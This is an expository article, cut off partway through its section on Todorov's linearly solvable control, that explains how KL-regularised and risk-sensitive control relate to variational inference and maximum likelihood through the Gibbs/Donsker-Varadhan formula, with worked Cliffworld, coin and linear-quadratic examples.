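# KL-regularised control and risk-sensitive control, and their parallel with variational inference and maximum likelihood

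## Markov decision processes, KL divergence, maximum likelihood and variational inference

KL-regularised control and risk-sensitive control both change the objective in sequential decision-making. KL-regularised control subtracts a penalty when the decision-maker departs from a reference behaviour, while risk-sensitive control makes the objective favour or penalise risk. The two methods lead to the same formula, although they look unrelated.

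Maddison, Lawson and colleagues (2017) observed in *Particle Value Functions* that KL-regularised control resembles variational inference, a method for approximating probabilities that are too hard to compute exactly, and that risk-sensitive control, which scores behaviour by an exponential utility of total reward, resembles maximum likelihood. The analogy treats the course of events as a hidden variable and an imagined signal of success, the optimality variable, as the observed data. It is exact under some conditions and fails under others, and stating them requires a few definitions and one formula about averages of exponentials.

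### Decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that makes choices one step at a time in an environment that may respond randomly. The finite-horizon version has finite sets of states and actions, a last step $T$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

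Cliffworld, a test problem from Maddison and colleagues, is a small example of a Markov decision process. The states are the cells of a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts at one end of the northern edge, the goal is at the other end, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. The actions are steps north, east, south and west. The reward is −100 for stepping onto the cliff, 100 for reaching the goal, and −1 for every other step. The episode ends when the agent reaches the cliff or the goal; otherwise it ends after 24 steps.

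A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and it may also depend on the number of steps remaining. For example, one policy chooses each of the four directions with probability 1/4. A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in one run, such as going one step south, eleven east and one north into the goal. The return $R(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. That route takes twelve ordinary steps before the last one, so its return is $100 - 12 = 88$. An agent that heads east from the start gets a return of $-100$.

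The policy and the environment together determine how probable each trajectory is:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\,\prod_{t=0}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Standard treatments such as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) use the same product of policy factors and transition factors. Only the policy factors, $\pi$, can be chosen. Transitions in Cliffworld are deterministic, so the transition factors all equal 1 along any possible route, and the random policy takes the thirteen-move route with probability $(1/4)^{13}$, about one in 67 million. If the grid were icy and a step sometimes carried the agent sideways, some transition factors would be below 1, and changing the policy would not raise them.

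The goal of classical reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]$. Many papers also discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, point out that discounting is equivalent to having a probability $1-\gamma$ at each step of moving permanently to a state with no reward, so the undiscounted version loses little generality.

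### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution $q$ from a distribution $p$ is the average, under $q$, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q,p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Logarithms are natural throughout. If $q$ is a fair coin and $p$ is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, then $\mathrm{KL}(q,p) = 0.5\log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.1) = 0.511$. Swapping the coins gives 0.368, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite whenever $q$ gives positive probability to an outcome that has probability zero under $p$.

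Sanov's theorem, which Blumenthal and colleagues use to motivate the measure, relates these numbers to sampling probabilities. The probability that $N$ independent samples from $p$ have frequencies close to $q$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-N\,\mathrm{KL}(q,p)}$. For the two coins, the KL divergence is 0.511, so each further toss of the biased coin multiplies the chance of an even split by about $e^{-0.511} \approx 0.6$. A penalty on KL divergence is therefore larger when the new behaviour is less likely to arise by chance under the old behaviour.

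The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. This follows from the inequality $\log u \le u - 1$, which is an equality only at $u = 1$. Summing over the outcomes to which $q$ gives positive probability,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(q,p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \le \sum_x \big(p(x) - q(x)\big) \le 0.$$

Everything below rests on this fact and some rearranging.

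### Maximum likelihood with a hidden variable

A statistician who fits a model by maximum likelihood picks the parameter values under which the observed data are most probable. Many models explain an observation $x$ through something nobody observed, a hidden (or latent) variable $z$. The model first draws $z$ from a prior $p_\theta(z)$ and then draws $x$ from $p_\theta(x \mid z)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The probability of the data alone, summed over everything the hidden variable might have been, is the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence:

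$$p_\theta(x) = \sum_z p_\theta(z)\,p_\theta(x \mid z).$$

Suppose a box holds two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.1. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it once and reports heads without showing the coin. Let $x$ be the result of the toss and $z$ the kind of coin. If the box holds equal numbers of each kind, each has prior probability 0.5. The marginal likelihood of heads is then $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, and its logarithm is $-0.693$.

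Now suppose the share $\theta$ of heads-prone coins is unknown, and we draw ten coins with replacement, tossing each coin once, and get seven heads. The model's probability of heads is $0.1 + 0.8\,\theta$. The data are most probable when this equals 0.7, so the maximum likelihood estimate of $\theta$ is 0.75.

Few models are this easy. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the logarithm being outside the sum over hidden values, which prevents the log likelihood from splitting into simple pieces. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) gives the example of $n$ data points that come from $K$ clusters with unknown centres. When expanded, the marginal likelihood has one term for every way of assigning points to clusters, or $K^n$ terms in total. With three clusters and a hundred points, that is about $5 \times 10^{47}$ terms.

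### Variational inference

The same sum makes it hard to infer the hidden variable from the data. By Bayes' rule, the posterior distribution is $p(z \mid x) = p(x,z)/p(x)$, whose denominator is the marginal likelihood. Variational inference replaces the sum with a search over a fixed family of tractable distributions $q(z)$ for the member with the smallest divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q, p(z \mid x))$ from the posterior.

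That objective contains the very posterior that is out of reach. Expanding it gets round the problem. Since $\log p(z \mid x) = \log p(x,z) - \log p(x)$, and $\log p(x)$ does not depend on $z$,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q, p(z \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x,z)] + \log p(x).$$

Give the computable part, with its sign reversed, a name of its own, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

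$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x,z)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z)].$$

Moving terms across then gives the identity

$$\log p(x) = \mathrm{ELBO}(q) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q, p(z \mid x)\big).$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so any change to $q$ that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount, and we can search for the best $q$ without computing the marginal likelihood. Because the divergence cannot be negative, the ELBO never exceeds $\log p(x)$, and equals it only when $q$ is the exact posterior. Textbooks often derive the bound from Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms; *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (2025) derives it this way. The identity is more informative because it also gives the size of the gap between the ELBO and $\log p(x)$.

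Splitting $\log p(x,z)$ into $\log p(z) + \log p(x \mid z)$ puts the ELBO in a second form:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q, p(z)\big).$$

The first term is higher when $q$ puts more probability on hidden values that explain the data well. The second is a penalty for moving $q$ away from the prior.

For the single toss that came up heads, the true posterior is 0.9/0.1 in favour of the heads-prone coin. If the approximate posterior $q$ is 0.5/0.5, it equals the prior, so its KL divergence from the prior is zero and the ELBO is $0.5\log 0.9 + 0.5\log 0.1 = -1.204$. The gap to the log marginal likelihood is $-0.693 - (-1.204) = 0.511$, which is the divergence between a fair coin and a 0.9/0.1 coin computed earlier. Other choices of $q$ give the following values.

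| Probability $q$ gives to the heads-prone coin | Expected log likelihood | KL from the prior | ELBO | KL from the true posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.204 | 0 | −1.204 | 0.511 |
| 0.7 | −0.765 | 0.082 | −0.847 | 0.154 |
| 0.9 | −0.325 | 0.368 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 1.0 | −0.105 | 0.693 | −0.799 | 0.105 |

The last two columns sum to $-0.693$ in every row, up to rounding. Certainty that the coin was heads-prone fits the toss best, but the KL penalty for moving away from the prior is larger than the gain in fit.

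Blei and colleagues describe how the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm links variational inference and maximum likelihood when the parameters $\theta$ are also unknown. EM alternates between setting $q$ to the exact posterior under the current $\theta$, which makes the ELBO equal to the log-likelihood, and choosing the $\theta$ that maximises the ELBO with $q$ held fixed. For the seven heads in ten tosses and a starting guess of $\theta = 0.5$, the posterior probability that a toss came from a heads-prone coin is 0.9 for each head and 0.1 for each tail. The new $\theta$ is the average of these probabilities over the ten tosses, 0.66. The next round gives 0.715, and further rounds approach the maximum likelihood estimate of 0.75.

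This works because $q$ is free to become the posterior. If $q$ had to stay at 0.5/0.5 for every toss, $\theta$ would enter the ELBO only through the term $\mathrm{KL}(q, p_\theta(z))$. That term is zero at $\theta = 0.5$, so the ELBO would peak there regardless of the outcomes of the tosses. Restricting $q$ can therefore change the parameter estimate as well as loosen the bound. Blei and colleagues make a related point about choosing between models by comparing their ELBOs. This sometimes works, but theory does not justify it, because the gap between the bound and the log likelihood may differ from model to model.

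### The Gibbs or Donsker–Varadhan formula

Nothing in the derivation of the ELBO required $\log p(x \mid z)$ to be a log likelihood. Any function will do, and the general statement is the one on which both kinds of control depend. Let $p$ be a probability distribution and $f$ a function for which the average $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{f}]$ is finite. Then

$$\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{f}\big] = \max_q \big\{\, \mathbb{E}_q[f] - \mathrm{KL}(q,p) \,\big\},$$

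and the one distribution that attains the maximum is $p$ reweighted by the exponential of $f$:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{f(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{f}]}.$$

The proof takes three lines when $x$ ranges over a finite set. Write $Z$ for $\mathbb{E}_p[e^f]$. The definition of $q^*$ gives, for any $q$ that puts no weight where $p$ has none,

$$\log\frac{q(x)}{q^*(x)} = \log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - f(x) + \log Z.$$

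Average both sides under $q$ and rearrange:

$$\log Z = \mathbb{E}_q[f] - \mathrm{KL}(q,p) + \mathrm{KL}(q,q^*).$$

The last term is never negative and is zero only when $q = q^*$, which proves the claim. If $q$ puts weight where $p$ has none, $\mathrm{KL}(q,p)$ is infinite, so $q$ cannot be optimal. Singh, Wongso and colleagues (2025), in *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference*, state the theorem for general probability spaces, where integrals replace sums and the argument is otherwise much the same.

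When $p$ is the prior and $f$ is the log likelihood $\log p(x \mid z)$, the objective is the ELBO, $Z$ is the marginal likelihood and $q^*$ is the posterior. The equation with three terms on its right is then the ELBO identity. If $q$ is restricted to a family of distributions, the maximum ELBO is below $\log Z$ by the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(q,q^*)$ in that family.

Often the penalty needs an adjustable weight. For any number $\beta > 0$, putting $\beta f$ in place of $f$ and dividing by $\beta$ gives

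$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\beta f}\big] = \max_q \Big\{\, \mathbb{E}_q[f] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q,p) \,\Big\}.$$

For negative $\beta$, the division reverses the inequality, so the maximum over $q$ becomes a minimum and the KL term's sign becomes positive.

The formula can also run the other way. Fix $q$ and let $f$ vary, and the inequality between the two sides rearranges into

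$$\mathrm{KL}(q,p) = \max_f \big\{\, \mathbb{E}_q[f] - \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{f}] \,\big\},$$

with the maximum at $f = \log(q/p)$ if $q$ and $p$ allow the same outcomes. Rodríguez Gálvez, in *The Gibbs variational principle and the Donsker-Varadhan lemma*, keeps the two names apart, using Gibbs's for the maximum over distributions and Donsker and Varadhan's for the maximum over functions, and shows that each is the convex dual of the other. Most authors are less careful and use either name for either formula.

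Sources also differ on whom to credit. Rodríguez Gálvez traces the first version to the physicist J. W. Gibbs's 1902 book on statistical mechanics, but admits to being unable to follow the original argument. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) also credits the result essentially to Gibbs, with rigorous versions going back at least to Kullback's work in information theory and Sanov's on rare events. Singh and colleagues find the finite case as an exercise in Kullback's 1959 textbook, cite Donsker and Varadhan (1976) for the general case, and note that Zellner rediscovered the result in statistics in 1988. In learning theory, it is the "change of measure" lemma behind PAC-Bayes bounds, which guarantee how well a learned predictor will do on new data. *Information from coincidences* (2026) explains that in this setting $p$ is a prior over hypotheses and $f$ is a negative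 multiple of a hypothesis's loss. *Information on trajectories* (2026) applies the formula, with the gap term written out, to distributions over whole random paths.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, follows the rediscoveries furthest and reduces them to one line of algebra. Let $p_\lambda$ be the distribution proportional to $p\,e^{\lambda f}$, and let $A(\lambda) = \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{\lambda f}]$. For any $q$ with a finite average of $f$, and any two values of $\lambda$,

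$$\mathrm{KL}(q,p_{\lambda_2}) - \mathrm{KL}(q,p_{\lambda_1}) = A(\lambda_2) - A(\lambda_1) + (\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)\,\mathbb{E}_q[f].$$

Setting $\lambda_1 = 0$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$ gives the three-term equation of the proof. Dymetman finds the same result in physics, where $-\log Z$ is a free energy, in machine learning as the ELBO, and in probability theory as the Gibbs variational principle. It also appears in the control theory of Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s and in work on fine-tuning language models, where researchers, by Dymetman's account, largely arrived at it independently.

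## Risk-sensitive control with exponential utility

The left side of the weighted Gibbs formula is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{\beta f}]$. Risk-sensitive control maximises this quantity when $p$ is the distribution over trajectories under some policy and $f$ is the return. Economists derived the same expression by asking what a gamble is worth to someone who dislikes or enjoys risk.

### Utility and the certainty equivalent

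A utility function $u$ assigns a number to each possible return $R$, with higher numbers for higher returns. In expected utility theory, a decision-maker ranks gambles by $\mathbb{E}[u(R)]$. These averages have no natural scale, because doubling $u$ or adding a constant to it leaves the ranking unchanged. Inverting $u$ brings the result back to units of reward:

$$V = u^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[u(R)]\big).$$

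Economists call $V$ the certainty equivalent, the sure return that the decision-maker judges as good as the gamble. If $u$ is concave, meaning that each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before, $V$ is at most the expected return and the decision-maker is risk-averse. If $u$ is convex, $V$ is at least the expected return and the decision-maker is risk-seeking.

Risk-sensitive control uses the exponential utility $u(x) = \mathrm{sgn}(\beta)\,e^{\beta x}$. The sign in front keeps $u$ increasing when $\beta$ is negative. Inverting it gives the risk-sensitive value

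$$V_\beta(R) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big].$$

The formula is undefined at $\beta = 0$, but it tends to the expected return as $\beta$ approaches zero, so $V_0(R)$ means $\mathbb{E}[R]$.

A fair coin toss that pays 0 or 10 has an expected return of 5. At $\beta = 0.5$, the average of $e^{0} = 1$ and $e^{5} = 148.4$ is 74.7, and the value is $2 \log 74.7 = 8.63$. At $\beta = -0.5$, the average of $1$ and $e^{-5} = 0.0067$ is 0.503, and the value is $-2\log 0.503 = 1.37$, so a person with this $\beta$ would sell the toss for 1.37.

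### Why the exponential

Many other functions are concave or convex, and some describe people's attitudes to money better. The exponential has an advantage in problems with several steps. Adding a sure amount $\Delta$ to every possible return multiplies $e^{\beta R}$ by $e^{\beta\Delta}$, and the logarithm turns that factor back into a sum:

$$V_\beta(R + \Delta) = V_\beta(R) + \Delta.$$

Rewards the agent has already collected are a sure amount of this kind. They raise the value of every option by the same number, so they cannot affect which option is best.

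The square-root utility $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$ lacks this property. Suppose an agent with this utility can choose between the coin toss and a sure 4. If it has collected nothing so far, the toss has a certainty equivalent of $(\tfrac12\sqrt{10})^2 = 2.5$, so it takes the sure 4. If it has already collected 100, the toss adds 4.94 to its certainty equivalent, so it chooses the toss. The agent must therefore remember its running total, even if the total does not affect the rest of the environment. With exponential utility at $\beta = -0.5$, the toss adds 1.37 to the certainty equivalent in both cases.

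Only linear and exponential utilities preserve the ranking of gambles when all prizes shift by any amount $\Delta$. For such a utility, $u(x+\Delta)$ and $u(x)$ represent the same preferences. Two utilities that rank all gambles alike differ only in scale and offset, so $u(x+\Delta) = a(\Delta)\,u(x) + b(\Delta)$. Differentiating in $x$ gives $u'(x+\Delta) = a(\Delta)\,u'(x)$. The slope $u'$ changes by the same factor over every interval of length $\Delta$, so $u'$ is either exponential or constant.

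The economist John Pratt expressed the same fact through a local measure of risk aversion, $-u''(x)/u'(x)$, in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (2013, first published in 1964). For the exponential utility, this measure equals $-\beta$ at every $x$. Howard and Matheson (1972) then applied constant risk sensitivity to sequential decision problems in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*.

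### How the value changes with β

For small $\beta$, the risk-sensitive value is approximately the mean plus a multiple of the variance. Stanford's *Risk Averse Control*, a set of lecture slides, derives this for costs; the derivation for returns is the same. Expanding the exponential gives

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}] = 1 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[R] + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[R^2] + \dots$$

Applying $\log(1+y) = y - y^2/2 + \dots$ and keeping terms up to $\beta^2$ gives

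$$\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}] = \beta\,\mathbb{E}[R] + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2\big(\mathbb{E}[R^2] - \mathbb{E}[R]^2\big) + \dots$$

Dividing by $\beta$ yields

$$V_\beta(R) = \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[R] + O(\beta^2).$$

If the return has a normal distribution, the higher-order terms vanish and the formula is exact. The coin's return has mean 5 and variance 25, so its approximation is $5 + 12.5\,\beta$.

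| β | Value of the coin | Mean plus β/2 times variance |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.35 | −20 |
| −0.5 | 1.37 | −1.25 |
| −0.1 | 3.80 | 3.75 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 6.20 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 8.63 | 11.25 |
| 2 | 9.65 | 30 |

The approximation soon falls outside the range of possible payments. At $\beta = -0.5$ it values the coin at $-1.25$, so someone who ranked gambles by it would pay to avoid a toss that cannot lose them money. The exact value never leads to this mistake, because a gamble that pays at least as much as another in every case has a risk-sensitive value at least as high. Variance counts good and bad surprises equally, whereas the exponential with negative $\beta$ gives more weight to the bad ones.

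For large $\beta$, the value approaches the best possible return. Suppose the best return $M$ has probability $p$. For positive $\beta$ the average of $e^{\beta R}$ is at least $p\,e^{\beta M}$ and at most $e^{\beta M}$, so

$$M + \frac{\log p}{\beta} \le V_\beta(R) \le M.$$

The left side tends to $M$ as $\beta$ grows, however small $p$ is. By the same argument, the value tends to the worst possible return as $\beta$ goes to minus infinity.

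In Cliffworld, for example, the random policy has a one-in-67-million chance of taking the route with return 88. The logarithm of that probability is $-18.0$, so at $\beta = 1$ the policy has a value of at least $88 - 18 = 70$, even though most of its runs end in large negative rewards, as Maddison and colleagues note.

Between these extremes the value never falls as $\beta$ rises. Take $0 < \alpha < \beta$. Since $e^{\beta R} = (e^{\alpha R})^{\beta/\alpha}$ and raising to a power above 1 is a convex operation, Jensen's inequality gives

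$$\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}] \ge \big(\mathbb{E}[e^{\alpha R}]\big)^{\beta/\alpha}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\beta$ gives $V_\beta \ge V_\alpha$. For $\alpha < \beta < 0$, the power lies between 0 and 1, which reverses the inequality, and dividing by the negative $\beta$ reverses it again. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have opposite signs, the expected return lies between $V_\alpha$ and $V_\beta$. This result is for a fixed policy, so it does not imply that optimising with a higher $\beta$ produces a policy with a higher expected return.

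### The multiplicative Bellman equation

A Bellman equation computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Let $V^\pi_t(s)$ be the risk-sensitive value of the rewards from step $t$ to the last step $T$, for an agent that is in state $s$ at step $t$ and follows policy $\pi$. Let $W^\pi_t(s) = e^{\beta V^\pi_t(s)}$, which is an ordinary average:

$$W^\pi_t(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{\beta(r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T)} \,\big|\, s_t = s\big].$$

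The exponential of a sum is a product, so the current reward separates from the later ones:

$$e^{\beta(r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T)} = e^{\beta r_t}\; e^{\beta(r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T)}.$$

Given the action $a$ and the next state $s'$, the first factor is the constant $e^{\beta r(s,a)}$. By the Markov property, the average of the second factor is $W^\pi_{t+1}(s')$. Averaging over actions and next states then gives the multiplicative Bellman equation,

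$$W^\pi_t(s) = \sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta r(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, W^\pi_{t+1}(s'), \qquad W^\pi_{T+1} = 1.$$

Rewards multiply here where the ordinary recursion for expected return would add them.

Two sources of randomness enter this equation, the agent's choice of action and the environment's response. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) gives each its own line, in units of reward:

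$$Q^\pi_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{\beta V^\pi_{t+1}(s')},$$

$$V^\pi_t(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s)\,e^{\beta Q^\pi_t(s,a)}.$$

The agent can choose the probabilities in the second line only. A certainty equivalent is never higher than the best outcome of the gamble, so the agent does best by always taking the action with the highest $Q$. The optimal value therefore satisfies

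$$V^*_t(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{\beta V^*_{t+1}(s')} \Big\}.$$

The right side uses the optimal values at the next step because raising any of them can only raise the whole expression. Working backwards from the last step produces an optimal policy, which can be deterministic whether $\beta$ is positive or negative. The environment's response still enters through an exponential average, so an agent with positive $\beta$ gives extra weight to high-value next states when it compares actions, but it cannot choose which state occurs.

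In terms of $W$, the maximum over actions remains a maximum when $\beta$ is positive but becomes a minimum when $\beta$ is negative, because $e^{\beta V}$ then falls as $V$ rises. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Expectation* that a program that maximises the scaled score $\beta Q$ picks the worst action when $\beta$ is negative.

Suppose the agent tosses the coin once and then chooses between a second toss and a sure 4. At $\beta = 0.5$, the second toss has $W = 74.7$ and the sure 4 has $W = e^{2} = 7.4$. The agent chooses the second toss because its $W$ is larger. Multiplying by another 74.7 for the first toss gives about 5,581, which corresponds to a value of 17.25, twice that of one toss. At $\beta = -0.5$, the two options have $W = 0.503$ and $W = e^{-2} = 0.135$. The agent now chooses the sure 4 because its $W$ is smaller, and the whole problem is worth $1.37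 + 4 = 5.37$. The result of the first toss does not affect the choice in either case.

A purchasing problem from Stanford's slides has more steps. A buyer must buy one item within four periods. Each period brings a new price, equally likely to be any of $\sqrt1, \sqrt2, \dots, \sqrt{10}$, and the buyer sees it before deciding whether to buy or wait. A buyer who reaches the last period must accept its price. Solving the recursion with the return equal to minus the price shows that a risk-neutral buyer accepts any of the three lowest prices in the first period, the three lowest in the second and the five lowest in the third. At $\beta = -2$, these numbers rise to four, five and six, because the risk-averse buyer accepts higher prices to avoid the gamble of waiting. The average price in the last period is 2.25, but at $\beta = -2$ facing that period is as bad as paying 2.59 for certain.

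Howard and Matheson solved finite problems by this backward recursion and also treated processes that never end. For a policy that does not change over time, the factors in the multiplicative equation form a matrix with entries $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,e^{\beta r(s,a)}\,p(s' \mid s,a)$. Each step multiplies $W$ by this matrix. If the policy can lead from every state to every other, the value per step approaches $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which $W$ grows or shrinks per step in the long run. Their policy iteration computes this value per step and the relative values of the states, switches each state to the action with the highest certainty equivalent, and repeats until no switch helps.

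Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, solve the problem for more general utilities than the exponential by extending the state to record the total so far. Chapman and Smith (2021), in *Classical Risk-Averse Control for a Finite-Horizon Borel Model*, prove that exponential utility needs no such extension even when states and actions are continuous, under conditions such as bounded costs. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, show that dynamic programming on the original states of an undiscounted problem can exactly optimise only linear and exponential utilities, even if it tracks the whole distribution of returns.

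### Linear systems with Gaussian noise

Control engineers know exponential utility best from linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, where the recursion has a closed form. They have used it for missile guidance, inventory control, vehicle suspensions and the orientation of satellites. In one dimension, let $x_t$ be an object's displacement from its target and $u_t$ the control, which is the action here. The object moves according to

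$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t,$$

where the noise $w_t$ is normal with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The reward at each step is $-\tfrac12(q x_t^2 + c\,u_t^2)$, so that both displacement and effort are costly, and the final reward is $-\tfrac12 q x_T^2$.

Suppose the optimal value at the next step is $-\tfrac12 P_{t+1} x^2$ plus a constant, as it is at the end with $P_T = q$. The next state is normal with mean $m = x_t + u_t$. Writing $P$ for $P_{t+1}$ and $z$ for the next state, a Gaussian integral gives

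$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta P z^2/2}\big] = -\frac12\,\frac{P}{1+\beta\sigma^2 P}\,m^2 - \frac{1}{2\beta}\log(1+\beta\sigma^2 P),$$

provided that $1+\beta\sigma^2 P$ is positive. The last term does not depend on the control. Risk sensitivity therefore changes the choice of control only by replacing $P$ with

$$\tilde P = \frac{P}{1+\beta\sigma^2 P}.$$

Maximising over $u_t$ then gives

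$$u_t = -\frac{\tilde P}{c + \tilde P}\,x_t, \qquad P_t = q + \frac{c\,\tilde P}{c + \tilde P}.$$

The second formula is the Riccati recursion, which computes $P_t$ backwards from the last step. When $\beta = 0$, $\tilde P = P$ and the recursion is the standard one. In several dimensions, $P$ is a matrix, the noise has covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and $\tilde P = (P^{-1} + \beta\Sigma)^{-1}$ when $P$ is invertible.

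At $\beta = 0$ the noise variance drops out of the control, and the agent acts as it would with no noise. Engineers call this certainty equivalence, though it has little to do with the certainty equivalent of a gamble. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, found that under exponential utility the best control is still linear in the state but depends on the noise covariance, so certainty equivalence fails. Jacobson also matched the controllers to those of deterministic games. Whittle (1981) extended the theory to agents that observe the state imperfectly. A modified form of certainty equivalence still holds in that case, and a version of the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a linear system from noisy measurements, estimates the state.

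If $c = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $P = 1$ at the last decision, a risk-neutral agent cancels half of the displacement. A risk-averse agent with $\beta = -0.5$ has $\tilde P = 2$ and cancels two thirds; with $\beta = -0.9$, it has $\tilde P = 10$ and cancels 91%. A risk-seeking agent with $\beta = 0.5$ cancels only 40% and relies more on favourable noise.

At $\beta = -1$ the value becomes minus infinity, whatever the agent does. The probability density of a large disturbance $w$ shrinks like $e^{-w^2/2\sigma^2}$, while $e^{\beta R}$ grows like $e^{|\beta| P w^2/2}$. Once $|\beta| P$ reaches $1/\sigma^2$, the growth at least cancels the shrinkage and the average is infinite. Whittle called this "neurotic breakdown". In a problem with several steps, avoiding it requires $1 + \beta\sigma^2 P_{t+1} > 0$ at every step. *Risk Sensitive Utility*, a set of lecture notes based on Whittle's work, places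 the critical point of a one-step problem at the value of $\beta$ where the formula for the control diverges. In this example that value is $-2$, but the average is already infinite at $-1$. Positive $\beta$ causes no breakdown here, because the returns are never above zero and so $e^{\beta R}$ is at most 1. In a finite-horizon problem with finitely many states and actions, neither sign of $\beta$ causes breakdown, because returns are bounded.

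Short of the breakdown, risk aversion can greatly reduce bad outcomes while raising the average cost moderately. Stanford's slides *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator* compare controllers for a chain of connected states. Moving from $\beta = 0$ to $\beta = -2$ raised the average cost from 0.320 to 0.386 and lowered the standard deviation of the cost only from 0.387 to 0.348. The certain cost that an agent with $\beta = -2$ would judge as bad as the uncertain cost fell much more, from 1.06 to 0.74, because the controller had reduced the rare high costs that dominate the exponential average.

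### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) lets a designer target a chosen share of bad outcomes, such as the worst 5% of storms for a drainage system, which exponential utility cannot do directly. At level $\alpha$, CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, compare the two on a thermostat and a stormwater system. They argue that exponential utility is harder to interpret once the mean–variance approximation fails, because $\beta$ then weights infinitely many moments of the return at once. For negative $\beta$, exponential utility bounds the tail through $\Pr(R \le r) \le e^{\beta(V_\beta - r)}$, but the bound can be loose. Its value also depends on the unit of reward. If the coin paid 0 or 20 instead of 0 or 10, its value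 at $\beta = -0.5$ would rise only from 1.37 to 1.39, whereas its CVaR at any level would double or stay at zero. However, CVaR lacks the simple recursion of exponential utility. A plan that is best by CVaR at the start may no longer be best by the same measure halfway through, and exact methods generally have to enlarge the state. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that a popular decomposition for optimising CVaR can return suboptimal policies, although a similar one is exact for value-at-risk, which is a single quantile of the return.

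## Linearly solvable control: Todorov and Kappen

In KL-regularised control, the exponential appears only in the solution, whereas in risk-sensitive control it is part of the objective. Emanuel Todorov, working in discrete time, and Bert Kappen, working in continuous time, found this independently in the mid-2000s and used it to make the Bellman equation linear. The equation is normally non-linear because it contains a maximum.

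### A controller that sets transition probabilities

Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), did away with the actions of an ordinary Markov decision process and let the controller pick the probabilities of the next state directly. The reference is the passive dynamics $\bar p(s' \mid s)$, the way the state moves when nobody controls it. The controller replaces them with probabilities $q(s' \mid s)$ of its own. It can choose any distribution, except that a move with probability zero under the passive dynamics must keep probability zero. At each step it collects a reward $r(s)$ that depends only on the state, and it pays $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence of its probabilities from the passive ones. The optimal value therefore satisfies

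$$V_t(s) = r(s) + \max_q \Big\{ \sum_{s'} q(s' \mid s)\,V_{t+1}(s') - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{s'} q(s' \mid s)\log\frac{q(s' \mid s)}{\bar p(s' \mid s)} \Big\}.$$

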